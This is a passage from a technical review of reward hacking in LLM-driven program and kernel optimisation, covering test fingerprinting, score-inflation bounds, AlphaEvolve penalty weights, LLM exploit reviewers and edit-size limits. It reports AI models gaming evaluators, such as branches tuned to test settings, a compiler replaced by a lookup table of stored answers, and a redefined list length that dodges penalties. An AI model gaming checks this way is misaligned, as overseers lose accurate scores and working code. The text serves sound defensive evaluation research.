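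| Failure mode | Kernels among the 16 | Example | Speed on the tests | Speed on the held-out configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint: fast on the measured configurations, neglected elsewhere | 9 | Sumcheck | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Wrong code in a branch that the tests never run | 2 | Lookup proof | 36.5 | wrong output |
| Strategy that suits only the test data | 3 | Bucket sorting | 6.87 | 1.02 |
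| Benign: the hardware allows no further gain there | 2 | Number-theoretic transform | 1.40 | 1.01 |
| Branch written for a held-out configuration that the task description gave away | 0 (4 more kernels passed this way) | Keccak hash | 10.4 | 15.7 |

Sumcheck is a step in many zero-knowledge proofs that multiplies *d* functions together and adds up the results. All the test configurations had *d* = 2, while the held-out one had *d* = 3 and a different number system. In the fourth round, Opus 4.7 added a branch of this form:

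```
if (d == 2u) {
    // hand-tuned code with three multiplications per pair
} else {
    // general method
}
```

In its explanation, the model called *d* = 2 "the benchmark case". No test ran the general method, so nothing in later rounds rewarded improvements to it. The final kernel was 8.14 times as fast as the seed on the tests but 10% slower on the held-out configuration. A better general kernel was possible, since GPT-5.5 wrote one that was 10.1 times as fast as the seed on the tests and 4.28 times as fast on the held-out configuration.

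The task description forbade kernels from treating such parameters as compile-time constants. The winning kernel complied because it read *d* at run time before choosing a branch. Gallego concludes that prompt rules of this kind don't help, since a model can get the same effect in a permitted form. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* also relies on prompt rules to stop agents from storing answers. Its rules describe the forbidden behaviour more directly but still depend on agents following them.

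In the lookup task, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote separate code for a second number system that the tests didn't use. One constant in that code was off by 5 in about 8.6 billion, which made the output wrong. GPT-5.5's code used the right constant and kept most of its speedup, running at 46 times the seed's speed on the tests and 27 times on the held-out configuration.

The bucket-sorting kernels did not check for a particular configuration. Gemini's code assigned one thread to each bucket, which is efficient if the data spreads evenly. In the held-out data, about 38% of the items went to a single bucket, so one thread had to process all of them.

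The averaging in the score also encourages uneven improvement. On a physics simulation tested at three grid sizes, Opus 4.7's winning kernel ran at 0.96 times the seed's speed on both larger grids but still scored 1.13 times as high overall, so its speed on the smallest grid must have been about 1.57 times the seed's. The kernel was also slower than the seed on the held-out size, which was a larger grid.

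In three runs, Gallego also scored each successive best kernel on the held-out configuration after the search ended. Speed on the tests and speed on the held-out configuration moved together until a fingerprint appeared in the code. After that, the kernels kept getting faster on the tests, but on the held-out configuration they ran slower than the seed or gave wrong results.

### Hiding the held-out configuration

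Three task descriptions named the held-out configuration by mistake. Four kernels had a branch written specially for that configuration and passed the held-out test, so the 30% figure counts them as successes. Together with the nine fingerprints and the two faulty branches, 15 of the 53 kernels (28%) exploited particular configurations.

Gallego then reran these three tasks with each model, once with the held-out configuration in the description and once without it. When the description included the configuration, four of the nine kernels had a branch for it. None of these four branches appeared in the runs without it. One other kernel from those runs had a branch for the hidden setting, a hash length of 32 bytes, but this is a standard length that a model can know from public documents. That kernel also handled the other lengths well and ran 20.8 times as fast as the seed on the held-out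 test.

The number of kernels that passed the held-out test hardly changed, from seven of nine with the information to eight of nine without it. Gallego puts more weight on an encryption task. GPT-5.5's kernel for it ran at 2.31 times the seed's speed with the information and 0.68 times without it, which he takes as a sign that the leak had hidden a failure to generalise. But on the same task, Gemini's kernel improved from 0.54 to 2.17 times the seed's speed without the information, and Opus's went from a wrong output to 2.29 times. With one run per condition, these changes in speed could be chance, so the disappearance of all four branches is better evidence.

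The 30% is also a rough estimate, because Gallego ran each combination of task and model only once, on one Apple chip. Treating the 53 gains as independent gives a 95% interval of about 20% to 44%. When he repeated Opus's sumcheck run, the new kernel again ran at 0.89 times the seed's speed on the held-out configuration, but this time because the model had sped up the multiplication for only one number system. On another task, the repeat found no improvement.

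### How much feedback can inflate a score

Gallego also proves a limit on how misleading a score can become. Suppose an evaluator averages a program's results over *N* test instances, drawn at random from those that occur in practice, and the search receives *k* bits of feedback in total. Let *B* be the range of possible scores. With probability at least 1 − β, no program in the search scores more than

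*r* = *B* · √( ((*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2*N*) )

above its true average. For large *k*, the possible inflation grows roughly as √(*k*/*N*), so four times as much feedback doubles it and four times as many test instances halve it. A search that learns only whether each new program beat the old one receives one bit per round.

A second theorem shows that a program can actually reach this rate of inflation if it can recognise test instances. Suppose configurations A and B are equally common in practice, but the test set happens to contain five of A and three of B. A program that is faster on A and equally slower on B gains nothing overall, yet it scores higher on the tests. By comparing such a program with a neutral one, the search learns which configuration is overrepresented. It can repeat this for every pair of configurations and then combine the results in one program. With *m* recognisable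 configurations, the expected inflation is at least

(σ/8) · √(*m*/*N*),

where σ is the amount by which the program can shift its result on each configuration. The search needs *m*/2 comparisons, so this also grows as √(*k*/*N*). With 48 test instances and 12 recognisable configurations, six comparisons can inflate a score by at least 3 points out of 100 on average, and by about 14 in Gallego's simulation. The proof checker Lean verified the proofs, taking two textbook inequalities as given.

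These results show how much a search can inflate its score, and an ordinary search may inflate it much less. They also show that three configurations give little protection. Even if Gallego's three had been drawn at random, the possible inflation after ten rounds of one-bit feedback would be *r* = 1.33 *B* at 95% confidence, more than the whole range of the score. Limiting it to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations, or about 67,000 with the detailed timings that his evaluator returned.

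### More steps, more gains that don't hold up

The limit on inflation rises with the number of steps. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, the Weco researchers tested whether actual inflation also rises. The full study is an appendix to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 100-step searches with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, three times per task and setting. The search had access to a public score, and the researchers measured a private one for comparison.

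On 43 KernelBench tasks, the public score was the kernel's speed-up on its own, and the private score was the speed-up of a whole training run that used it. On 10 problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of programming-contest problems such as packing and scheduling, the public score covered a limited set of test cases and the private score covered the full set. The researchers counted an optimisation as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private one did not.

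By this measure, 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones were reward hacking. These totals include runs in which the model reviewed its own work for signs of hacking. Without that review, the averages were 78.5% on KernelBench and 44.1% on ALE-Bench. On KernelBench, the rates ranged from 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex to 84.0% for Opus.

In the KernelBench runs, the share of tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. This gap can widen without later steps making the kernels worse, because a task with no gain of either kind can't count as a hack until the search finds a public gain. Still, someone who saw only the public score would have seen more false improvements after the longer search.

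The study doesn't explain why the rate at the last step, 57.8%, is well below the overall KernelBench rate of 73.8%. Subtracting one success rate from the other may partly explain the gap, because tasks with a real gain but no public one lower the difference.

For the review, the model received the search history, including code changes and scores, and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it found signs of exploitation, later prompts included a warning.

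| When the model reviewed the search | Hacking rate on KernelBench | Hacking rate on ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After each step, with probability 10% | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After each step, with probability 15% | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After each step, with probability 20% | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| Whenever the public score reached a new best | 59.1% | 64.8% |

There is no obvious reason for a review to help at 15% but not at 10% or 20%, so that result may not be reliable. Reviewing every new best score makes more sense, and it had the lowest rate on KernelBench but the highest on ALE-Bench.

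### Longer search on larger programs

The main study in *SpecBench* tests longer search on 30 large programming tasks, from a parser to an operating system. The visible tests check features one at a time, for example by running two database commands separately. The hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests.

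More search did not close this gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the runs, and in the worst tenth of cases the gap often widened. The typical gap grew late in the search for two of the three search strategies. It stayed flatter for the third, Autoresearch, which refines one program and keeps the best version so far. But with the coding agent Codex, Autoresearch had the largest gap of the three, so it is not a reliable fix.

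In one run, selection replaced a genuine program with an exploit. Codex had to write a C compiler, and it first wrote a real one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Elsewhere in the same search, it ran the test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its new program looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored answer. The search selected this version, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

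Adding combined-feature tests to the visible set cut the gap from 35 to 9 percentage points on a database task, but on the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points. More tests seem to help when the model could already do the work but had no incentive to, though they don't make a difficult task easier.

### Do these measures count honest failures?

A failed private test doesn't show why a program failed. Suppose a kernel takes 2% of a training run and a search makes it twice as fast. The whole run then takes 1% less time, and a small timing error could hide the gain. The Weco study would then record a real improvement as reward hacking. A kernel could also fail in training because it doesn't compute gradients, the values a model learns from. If the agent didn't know that its kernel was meant for training, the failure is partly due to the task description.

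On ALE-Bench, the study equates reward hacking with overfitting to the public cases. Deliberate exploits were rare in *SpecBench* too. Most failures there came from programs that missed unusual cases or whose features worked separately but not together.

Most of these failures still count as reward hacking under the broad definition, because the score rose without a matching gain. But they need different remedies. Testing on a hidden configuration can expose a fingerprint, more varied data can reduce overfitting, and a kernel that has reached the limit of the hardware needs no remedy.

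Gallego's grading is useful because it attaches a cause to each failure, with evidence that others can check. In his data, 5 of the 16 failures were overfitted strategies or benign, while 4 kernels that passed had used leaked information. His held-out test also times the kernel alone, so a real gain can't be masked by the run time of a much larger program.

The grades are not always clear-cut. A second LLM auditor, which was not shown the first one's grades, agreed with it on 15 of 21 kernels, and on 18 when the only question was whether a kernel was gamed or benign. The Weco study has no comparable breakdown, so its 73.8% is best read as the share of all KernelBench optimisations that produced a public gain but no gain in training, whatever the cause.

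*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) used a narrower definition of hacking and found a much lower rate. It examined 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch under stricter tests. Two LLM judges agreed in flagging six of them, and a manual review cleared two of those as ordinary specialisation, leaving four hacks, or less than 1%. This doesn't contradict the higher rates, because the stricter tests had probably already removed many weak kernels. The four hacks disappeared when the researchers removed the test inputs from the prompt and had the models write new kernels, which is consistent with Gallego's experiment with hidden configurations.

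### A lineage of agents that hacked less

In September 2026, members of the same Weco team reported a case in which exploitation fell with longer optimisation. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two nested searches. In the inner search, a research agent improves programs using a public score. The outer search rewrites the agent's own code and keeps a rewrite only if the agent's programs then do better on private data. In eight days, the outer search tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

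The researchers then tested three agents from this lineage on KernelBench, which had not been used in the selection. They used 38 combinations of a kernel and a training run, gave each agent 20 steps and averaged the results over three runs. A kernel counted as a hack if it was more than 1.02 times as fast on its own, but crashed in training or kept less than half of its speed-up there.

| Agent | Hacking rate | Combinations, out of 38 |
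|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 55% | 21 |
| After rewrite 47 | 39% | 15 |
| After rewrite 85 | 32% | 12 |
| Human-engineered agent | 39% | 15 |

The drop from 21 to 12 combinations is substantial, but the final agent leads the human-engineered one by only three combinations. These rates are not comparable with the 73.8% in the earlier study because that study used 100 steps, other models and a different threshold. The evidence comes from a single lineage, although the team completed two more runs of the outer search.

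Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites caused the drop. One simple candidate is that the final agent's prompts remind the model, whenever it writes code, that a private test will score the result and that it should prefer robust solutions. Another rewrite penalised unusually high scores, but a replay of the held-out runs showed that this never changed which program the agent chose. The final agent also repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever one test case failed. The repair was harmless, but an agent that can change how its own evaluation runs could also make a harmful change.

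The researchers say the search never explicitly optimised for the drop. That is true of kernels, but the outer search did select agents whose programs held up on private data, which works against overfitting in general. This may explain why the two Weco results are opposite. In the earlier study, every extra step selected for the public score, while in the lineage, every accepted rewrite had to improve the private score.

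Even a private score gives feedback once a search uses it to select rewrites. The outer search received a grade for each working rewrite, so by Gallego's argument it could eventually have overfitted to the private data too. The KernelBench results are stronger evidence because they never influenced the search.

### What makes a held-out test hard to game

A held-out configuration should be hard to guess as well as secret. Gallego proves this for programs that name particular configurations in their code. If a program names at most *L* of them and the likeliest one has probability μ, the expected inflation is at most

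2σ*L* · √(μ/*N*).

An encryption standard allows only a handful of parameter values, so a few branches can cover them all. If the test instead draws an input size from 100,000 possibilities, a branch written for one size is very unlikely to match. In two simulation tasks, the fingerprinted kernels had branches for sizes such as 256 and 1,024, and tests on the held-out sizes of 192 and 1,536 exposed them. But the low chance of a match doesn't apply to a branch that covers all sizes above 1,000, or to a strategy that suits only evenly spread data.

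The test also has to measure speed. Eight of Gallego's nine fingerprinted kernels gave the right output on the held-out configuration but ran slower than the seed, so a test that checked only correctness would have passed them.

Rerunning a program does not expose an evaluator error that recurs on every run. Oved and colleagues found data-transfer plans in the Cloudcast task that passed the delivery check but listed false prices for the network links. The simulator calculated the cost from the prices in the plan, so every rerun produced the same low cost. Only a comparison with the real network revealed the error.

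Reading the code can catch exploits that tests miss. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark built from programming-contest problems, reports that an LLM judge was highly effective in clear cases and that held-out tests added very little. Shetty and Jain (2025) had GPT-5 judge attempts to speed up real software, using a written list of criteria and a majority vote. It classified 30% of attempts as reward hacks, and 18% of all attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests. For kernels, Gallego recommends an automatic search for branches that test configuration values, because it takes little compute and finds every explicit fingerprint.

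### How little code a fingerprint needs

A fingerprint can be a single added branch, as in the sumcheck kernel. Such a branch can leave the general code in place and fit within most limits on edit size, and any editable region that includes the kernel leaves room for it.

Starting from existing code seems to preserve some generality. Younesian and colleagues tested optimised kernels on eight configurations per task that the agents had never seen, using only tasks where the original program handled the new configurations. Depending on the agent and programming language, 91% to 100% of the kernels adapted from existing ones still worked, compared with 60% to 90% of those written from scratch. However, writing a kernel from scratch is also harder, which may explain part of the gap. The agents also aimed for only about three versions, so these figures are weak evidence about a long search.

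One kernel that Gallego counts as a fingerprint had no added branch for a reviewer to find, and the two auditors disagreed over whether to call it a fingerprint or an overfitted strategy. The task was a form of multiplication used in cryptography, and Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared routine so that every thread kept a small table of 16 values. On the test configurations, the compiler inserted this routine three times per thread, and the kernel ran 2.10 times as fast as the seed. On the held-out configuration, it inserted the routine 15 times. The tables no longer fitted into the processor's fastest memory, and the kernel ran at 0.34 times the seed's speed. Its output was still correct, so only timing the kernel on that configuration revealed the slowdown. The model's ten rounds of reasoning contained no mention of the held-out configuration.

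## AlphaEvolve: penalties for broken constraints and how large they must be

Many of the fingerprinted kernels broke no rule, so the evaluator had nothing to penalise. An evaluator can either subtract a penalty from the score of a program that breaks a rule, such as by dropping data or exceeding a memory budget, or reject the program. AlphaEvolve's customers write their own evaluators, so they have to make this choice, and Google has published advice on it.

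### What Google advises

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* describes the danger with a formula. Suppose the evaluator computes

objective = score − *w* × penalty,

where *w* is the penalty weight. AlphaEvolve may discover that ignoring the constraint gives a higher objective than respecting it. Google Cloud recommends raising the weight substantially. If the behaviour persists, the user should add a sentence to the problem description, such as "Solutions violating constraint X are invalid regardless of score."

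That sentence changes only what the LLM reads. If the evaluator still gives higher scores to programs that break the constraint, the search will favour any that the LLM writes anyway. In Gallego's kernel searches, a model followed the wording of a similar rule but achieved the forbidden effect another way.

Other checks on the same page don't depend on a weight. The evaluator can

- scan each program for operations it should not need, such as `eval`, `exec`, `getattr`, `os` and `sys`, and return no score if it finds one;
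- compare the code outside the EVOLVE-BLOCK markers with the original;
- run the program twice on the same input and compare the outputs, which exposes programs that rely on lucky random draws;
- treat a program that finishes in microseconds as one that has probably stored the answer;
- keep the scoring code in a separate file that the LLM can't see.

A route planner that leaves out villages would pass all five. It uses no forbidden operations, gives the same answer every time and runs in a normal amount of time.

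Google Cloud recommends using fixed random seeds during the run and a held-out test of the winning programs afterwards to counter exploits that use rounding errors or leaked test data. Fixed seeds make scores comparable, but the search can overfit to them, so the held-out test is nearly essential.

### How large the weight must be

Suppose an honest program scores *S*ₕ, and a violator scores *S*ᵥ with a measured violation of size *d*. The violator ranks higher if

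*S*ᵥ − *w* · *d* > *S*ₕ, or equivalently (*S*ᵥ − *S*ₕ) / *d* > *w*.

Breaking a constraint raises the penalised score as long as the gain in score per unit of violation exceeds the penalty weight. A safe weight must therefore be larger than the highest such ratio that any program in the search can reach. Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, call this ratio the critical penalty coefficient for a pair of candidates, because their ranking reverses when the weight passes it.

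In an invented example, an honest program scores 0.70 and competes with two violators.

| Program | Score | Violation | Gain / violation | Objective at weight 1 | Weight 3 | Weight 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.70 | 0 | – | 0.70 | 0.70 | **0.70** |
| Large violator | 0.95 | 0.10 | 2.5 | **0.85** | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Small violator | 0.75 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.74 | **0.72** | 0.69 |

A penalty weight of 3 stops the large violator from winning, but the small one still wins. The small violator gains less in total but more per unit of violation, so the weight must exceed 5 to stop it. Someone who knows only about the large violator, and raises the weight until it stops winning, could easily settle on 3.

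The same thing can happen with the delivery vans. A penalty of 20 km per missing parcel stopped the planner from skipping 30 parcels, because skipping them saved less than 10 km each. But if the planner skips only one parcel, for a farm at the end of a 35 km detour, it saves 35 km and is penalised 20 km, so its score still improves by 15 km.

The penalty weight must also be higher early in a run, when valid programs still score poorly. If the best valid program scores only 0.50, the program with the small violation gains 0.25, and its ratio of gain to violation is 25. At a weight of 6, it still scores 0.69 after the penalty, so it is more likely to be chosen as a parent. By the time a valid program reaches 0.70, much of the population may descend from the violating program.

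For some problems, a safe weight can be worked out in advance. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* mentions a search for a network of 50 points with as many edges as possible but no loops of three or four edges. Suppose the score is the number of edges minus *w* times the number of forbidden loops. Deleting one edge from each forbidden loop makes any network valid, so a network with *e* edges and *c* forbidden loops can be turned into a valid one with at least *e* − *c* edges. Any weight above 1 therefore ranks the invalid network below that valid one. In route planning, no fixed weight is guaranteed to be safe for every map, because the saving from skipping one parcel depends on the map.

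### When no weight is large enough

If a violation can shrink without its gain shrinking too, the ratio of gain to violation has no upper limit, so for any penalty weight, a small enough violation still improves the score. Suppose drivers may work for eight hours, and exceeding that limit by one second on one route removes the need for another van, which saves 40 km. The violation is 1/3,600 of an hour, so the weight would have to exceed 144,000 km per hour. If an overrun of a tenth of a second saved the same distance, the weight would have to be ten times larger.

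A fixed penalty for any violation, added to the proportional one, solves this problem if it exceeds the largest possible gain from breaking the constraint. It fails when an exploit can inflate the score without limit. In Ishibashi and colleagues' experiments with Vesper, where the task was to pack circles into a square, some exploits scored above 10 billion, while the best valid programs scored about 2.636.

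Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends scores of −10,000 or −100,000 for programs that fail basic checks. Subtracting 100,000 from a score of 10 billion would hardly change the ranking, so the evaluator has to return the negative number instead of the program's score.

A penalty also has no effect on a violation that nobody measures, because its weight is then multiplied by zero. This was true of the missing experts before the Berkeley team added its rule about replicas. A subtler problem arises when the evaluator checks only part of a constraint. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that AlphaEvolve exploited evaluators that tested a condition such as positivity only at selected points.

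Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1. The function cos(200π*x*) equals 1 at all 101 points and −1 halfway between them. Its measured violation is zero, so its penalty is zero however large the weight is. Checking at random points would expose this function, but not one that is negative only in a very narrow range.

### Rejecting invalid programs or ranking them last

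Rejecting a program outright avoids having to choose a penalty weight. In AlphaEvolve, an evaluator can do this by returning `None`, which makes the search ignore the program. Similarly, *RSI-Forge* (2026), which turns research papers into tasks for AI agents, uses a separate judge model that gives zero reward to any submission that breaks the task's rules, however well it performs.

However, zero is not always a low score. *RSI-Forge* measures performance on a scale where the starting solution gets 0 and the target gets 1. If the reward follows this scale, a program that gets zero for breaking a constraint ties with the unchanged starting solution and beats a valid program that made performance worse. On a task like Cloudcast, where the score is a cost, zero would be the best possible score.

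Researchers in evolutionary computation use the term "death penalty" for rejecting every candidate that breaks a constraint. This discards even candidates that nearly satisfy the constraints, so the search can stall if valid candidates are rare.

*An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms* (Deb, 1998) proposed a ranking that lets candidates that narrowly break a constraint stay in the search, without a penalty weight. The ranking compares candidates two at a time under three rules.

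1. A valid candidate beats an invalid one.
2. Of two valid candidates, the one with the better score wins.
3. Of two invalid candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.

In the example above, the valid program ranks first, the one with the small violation second and the one with the large violation last. The method never trades score against violation, so a program that breaks a constraint can't outrank a valid one by scoring higher. If there are several constraints, their violations still have to be on a common scale before the method adds them.

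Deb first showed how sensitive ordinary penalties are to their weight. The task was to design a welded beam as cheaply as possible under five constraints, and the best known design had a cost of 2.38. Thirteen of 50 runs never found a valid design when the weight was 1. With large weights, every run found one, but most ended more than 50% above the best known cost. The first valid design scored so much better than the invalid ones that it took over the population, and the search converged around it.

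With Deb's three rules and a method for keeping the population varied, 28 of 50 runs came within 1% of the best design. The rules don't fully explain this result, because these runs also represented the beam's dimensions differently. When Deb used the rules with the original representation, the best run still ended 60% above the best known cost. Ranking valid candidates first keeps invalid ones from winning, but the search can still settle on the first valid candidate it finds.

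### Keeping invalid programs for their useful parts

Cheng and colleagues advise giving invalid programs a reduced score instead of zero, so that later programs can build on their useful parts. This seems to conflict with the advice to penalise violations as heavily as possible. Google's guidance contains the same conflict. One page recommends declaring violators invalid regardless of score, while *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends treating even hard constraints as soft penalties. A program that passes four of five tests should get 0.8 instead of `None`, so that its score reflects how close it is to passing them all.

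If the evaluator puts that 0.8 on the same scale as performance, the faulty program ranks above the valid one that scored 0.70. Subtracting 1 from the partial credit of every invalid program, as in the load-balancing example, lowers the faulty program's score to −0.2. It then ranks below all valid programs but above one that passes no tests, as Deb's rules require.

A continuous score can help a search. One problem in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* asks for an arrangement of cylinders that all touch one another. The obvious score is the number of touching cylinders, or minus infinity for an illegal arrangement. A continuous score based on the distances between the cylinders made the search faster and more successful.

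Runarsson and Yao call it overpenalisation to rank every invalid candidate below every valid one. Valid candidates can form separate groups, and a search may have to pass through invalid ones to get from one group to another. Their method, stochastic ranking, therefore sometimes lets an invalid candidate outrank a valid one. When it compares two candidates and at least one is invalid, it uses the score alone with a probability of 45% and the violation otherwise. They report significantly better results than the latest published ones on all but one of the benchmark problems they compared.

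*Decoupling Constraints from Two Directions for Evolutionary Constrained Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) summarises the ε-constrained method, which ignores constraint violations below a threshold, but only early in the search. *RDEx-CSOP* (2026), which combines this method with other search techniques, took first place on a 2025 benchmark of constrained numerical problems.

These successes may not carry over to searches that are prone to reward hacking. With a threshold of 0.02, the small violator in the example would count as valid and keep its full score of 0.75, so it would beat the honest program until the threshold dropped below 0.01. In a numerical problem, a slight change to a design usually changes the violation slightly, so a candidate with a small violation may be a step towards a valid one. But a program that gains its advantage from a missing check becomes valid only when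 an edit restores the check, and that edit also removes the advantage.

*REFINE* (2026), which evolves written strategies for sorting security alerts, draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of jump. Its strategies must have a recall of 1, so they must miss no genuine threat. A strategy with a recall of 0.875 may need only one more rule, but the next edit will take it either to 1 or down to 0.75. *REFINE* argues that putting violation first in the ranking discards such near misses because it treats all invalid strategies alike. Deb's third rule does not treat them alike, since it prefers a recall of 0.875 to one of 0.75. But the first rule puts both behind every valid strategy, however poor, so a near miss will rarely become a parent once valid strategies are common.

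The evidence from the Berkeley study concerns other failures, such as syntax errors and timeouts. Cheng and colleagues gave OpenEvolve an automatic retry for failed programs. In transaction scheduling, repairing a program with a syntax error improved the final score by a factor of 1.1. In a task about ordering the rows and columns of a table, one program exceeded its 600-second limit, but the repaired version took 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run.

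Neither fault had improved its program's score, since one program didn't run and the other didn't finish. Both programs became useful after repair, and neither had to outrank a valid program first. The examples therefore support keeping failed programs, but not scoring programs that break constraints high enough to compete with valid ones.

An optimiser can keep failed programs apart from successful ones by choosing parents according to the type of edit. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which trains a model to improve machine-learning programs, describes such a rule. The model receives only parents with a positive reward when it is asked to improve a program or combine two, and only a parent with a zero or negative reward when it is asked to debug one. A failed program can therefore have repaired descendants, but it can't take a successful program's place as a parent for the other edits.

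The debugging prompt in *Frontis-MA1* instructs the model to preserve the program's core idea unless the feedback shows that the idea can't be made valid. This instruction suits crashes better than exploits, because if the core idea is to skip most of the work, the feedback has to show that the idea itself is invalid.

### What AlphaEvolve's users reported

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) observed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months. The paper describes reward hacking as a frequent failure. One participant said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

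Another participant reported that the system had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length". A Python program can define its own type of list and choose the number that `len` returns for it. If the evaluator uses `len` to penalise missing elements, the program can avoid the penalty by returning a list that has 3 elements but a reported length of 300. Google's scan for forbidden operations would probably miss this, because defining a new type requires none of those operations. A safer evaluator accepts only plain data and counts the elements itself.

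Participants also had to choose penalty weights. One wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts) as possible. The search had trouble progressing because the score changed only when a whole hyperplane became unnecessary. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested allowing incomplete solutions but making the penalty for missed edges "pretty high".

The condition above shows how large the penalty weight might have to be. Suppose the shape has 200 edges, the best complete solution uses six hyperplanes, and a set of five misses one edge. Leaving out a hyperplane gains 1 point, and the violation is 1/200 of the edges, so the weight must exceed 200. A weight of 100 would subtract only half a point, so the incomplete solution would score higher. The participant also warned that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting all of them, so a near miss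 might not lead to a complete solution. Some users therefore also tracked the best score among solutions without violations.

Before a run, a critique agent (an LLM with a list of known exploits) checked the participant's evaluator for weaknesses. Bäuerle and colleagues report that it found common problems effectively, but that new exploits still often appeared during the search. Participants usually started with a short trial run, looked at what the search had exploited, and restarted with a corrected evaluator.

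The researchers don't count the exploits or report how many the critique agent caught, and they acknowledge that evidence for their tools' effectiveness is limited. Most of the researchers work for Google DeepMind, which makes AlphaEvolve. The participants had no strict limits on computing, so trial runs were less of a burden for them than they would be for most users.

A more demanding check is to attack the evaluator before using it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) presents BenchJack, an automated tool that writes working exploits for AI agent benchmarks. It reached nearly perfect scores on 9 of 10 benchmarks without solving any tasks. On four well-designed benchmarks, repeated rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to less than 10%.

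### Excluding flagged programs from the parent pool

A reviewer can also look for exploits during the search. In Vesper, a second agent reads each scored program and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs flagged as exploits can't become parents, even with a score of 10 billion.

Ishibashi and colleagues tested the review on packing 26 circles into a square, where the score is the sum of the radii. They ran each setting twice with the same token budget. The cheaper of the two models, gpt-5.1-codex-mini, did all the reviewing.

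| Model writing the programs | Access to past attempts | Share flagged | Programs per run, with / without review | Best valid score, with / without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | yes | 16.6% | 568 / 742 | 2.63110 / 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | no | 7.8% | 338 / 452 | 2.63599 / 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | yes | 0% | 87 / 90 | 2.61232 / 2.63598 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | no | 0% | 101 / 110 | 2.62721 / 2.63586 |

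The paper states that review improved the stronger model's results, but the model's best scores were the same with and without review in one setting and slightly worse with review in the other. Reviewing used tokens, so the stronger model wrote about a quarter fewer programs. Exploits dominated the scores in the runs without review, but those runs still produced excellent valid programs. The paper doesn't report when the exploits appeared, so the valid programs may have come first. With two runs per setting, small differences could also be due to chance.

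In the runs without review, the researchers discarded all scores above 3 afterwards. Unlike the ceiling on Cloudcast scores, this cutoff can't remove a breakthrough, because the circles' areas can't add up to more than the area of the square. The radii of 26 circles therefore can't add up to more than √(26/π), or about 2.88. The evaluator could have rejected higher scores during the run without using an LLM.

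Ishibashi and colleagues report how often the reviewer flagged programs, but not how many flagged programs were legitimate or how many exploits it missed. No impossible score survived the review, so it seems to have caught the most blatant exploits, but a packing with slightly overlapping circles could have gone unnoticed. *Frontis-MA1* also gives no error rates for its judge, which reads programs before they run during training and assigns −0.5 to exploits, such as shuffling a sample answer file and submitting it.

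Other evidence suggests that such judges make mistakes. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* cites several studies that found exploit detectors easy to fool and unreliable. Detectors can also flag legitimate programs, as happened in *KernelBench-Verified*. A false alarm removes one legitimate program and its possible descendants from the search. A missed exploit can do more damage because it may become the top-ranked parent. The paper on Vesper mentions one condition in which 29 of 352 programs were flagged. If a reviewer had an independent 90% chance of catching each of 29 exploits, it would have about a 5% chance of catching them all.

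## Limits and penalties on edit size: what they measure and what they miss

Penalties, rejections and LLM reviewers judge a program after the model has written it. An edit-size limit restricts in advance how much the model may change existing code, so the user doesn't have to foresee which rule a program might break. Cheng and colleagues recommend limiting the number of changed lines. But some of the clearest exploits were tiny. Many of GenProg's bad patches amounted to a single deletion, and the missing slice in CacheCraft was five characters long.

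### Four quantities that go by the name of edit size

People who talk about the size of an edit may mean any of four things:

- step change, the amount of text that differs between a parent and its child;
- total change, the amount that differs between the seed program and the current one;
- program length;
- behavioural change, or how differently two programs act on the same inputs.

The usual controls limit only the text.

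| Control | What it limits | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on changed lines per edit | Step change | A large total change, built up over many edits |
| Cap on the program's characters | Length | Replacing the whole program with another of the same length |
| Penalty per line of code | Length, if the penalty outweighs the gain | The same |
| Reward for a small edit distance | Step change if the reference is the parent, total change if it is the seed | Any short edit, whatever it does |

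Suppose a seed program has 200 lines and each edit may change up to 20. Ten edits could replace every line and still leave the program 200 lines long. But they could also switch one line back and forth, leaving the program unchanged.

Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines added in a typical run were identical to lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier, usually about five iterations before. In runs of 100 iterations, the median winning program was six edits away from the seed on mathematical tasks and four on programming contests. A limit of 20 lines per edit would therefore allow a total change of at most 120 lines on the mathematical tasks and 80 on the contests. Program length reflected little of this activity. The median program ended at 1.33 times its seed's length on the mathematical tasks and at about the same length on the contests.

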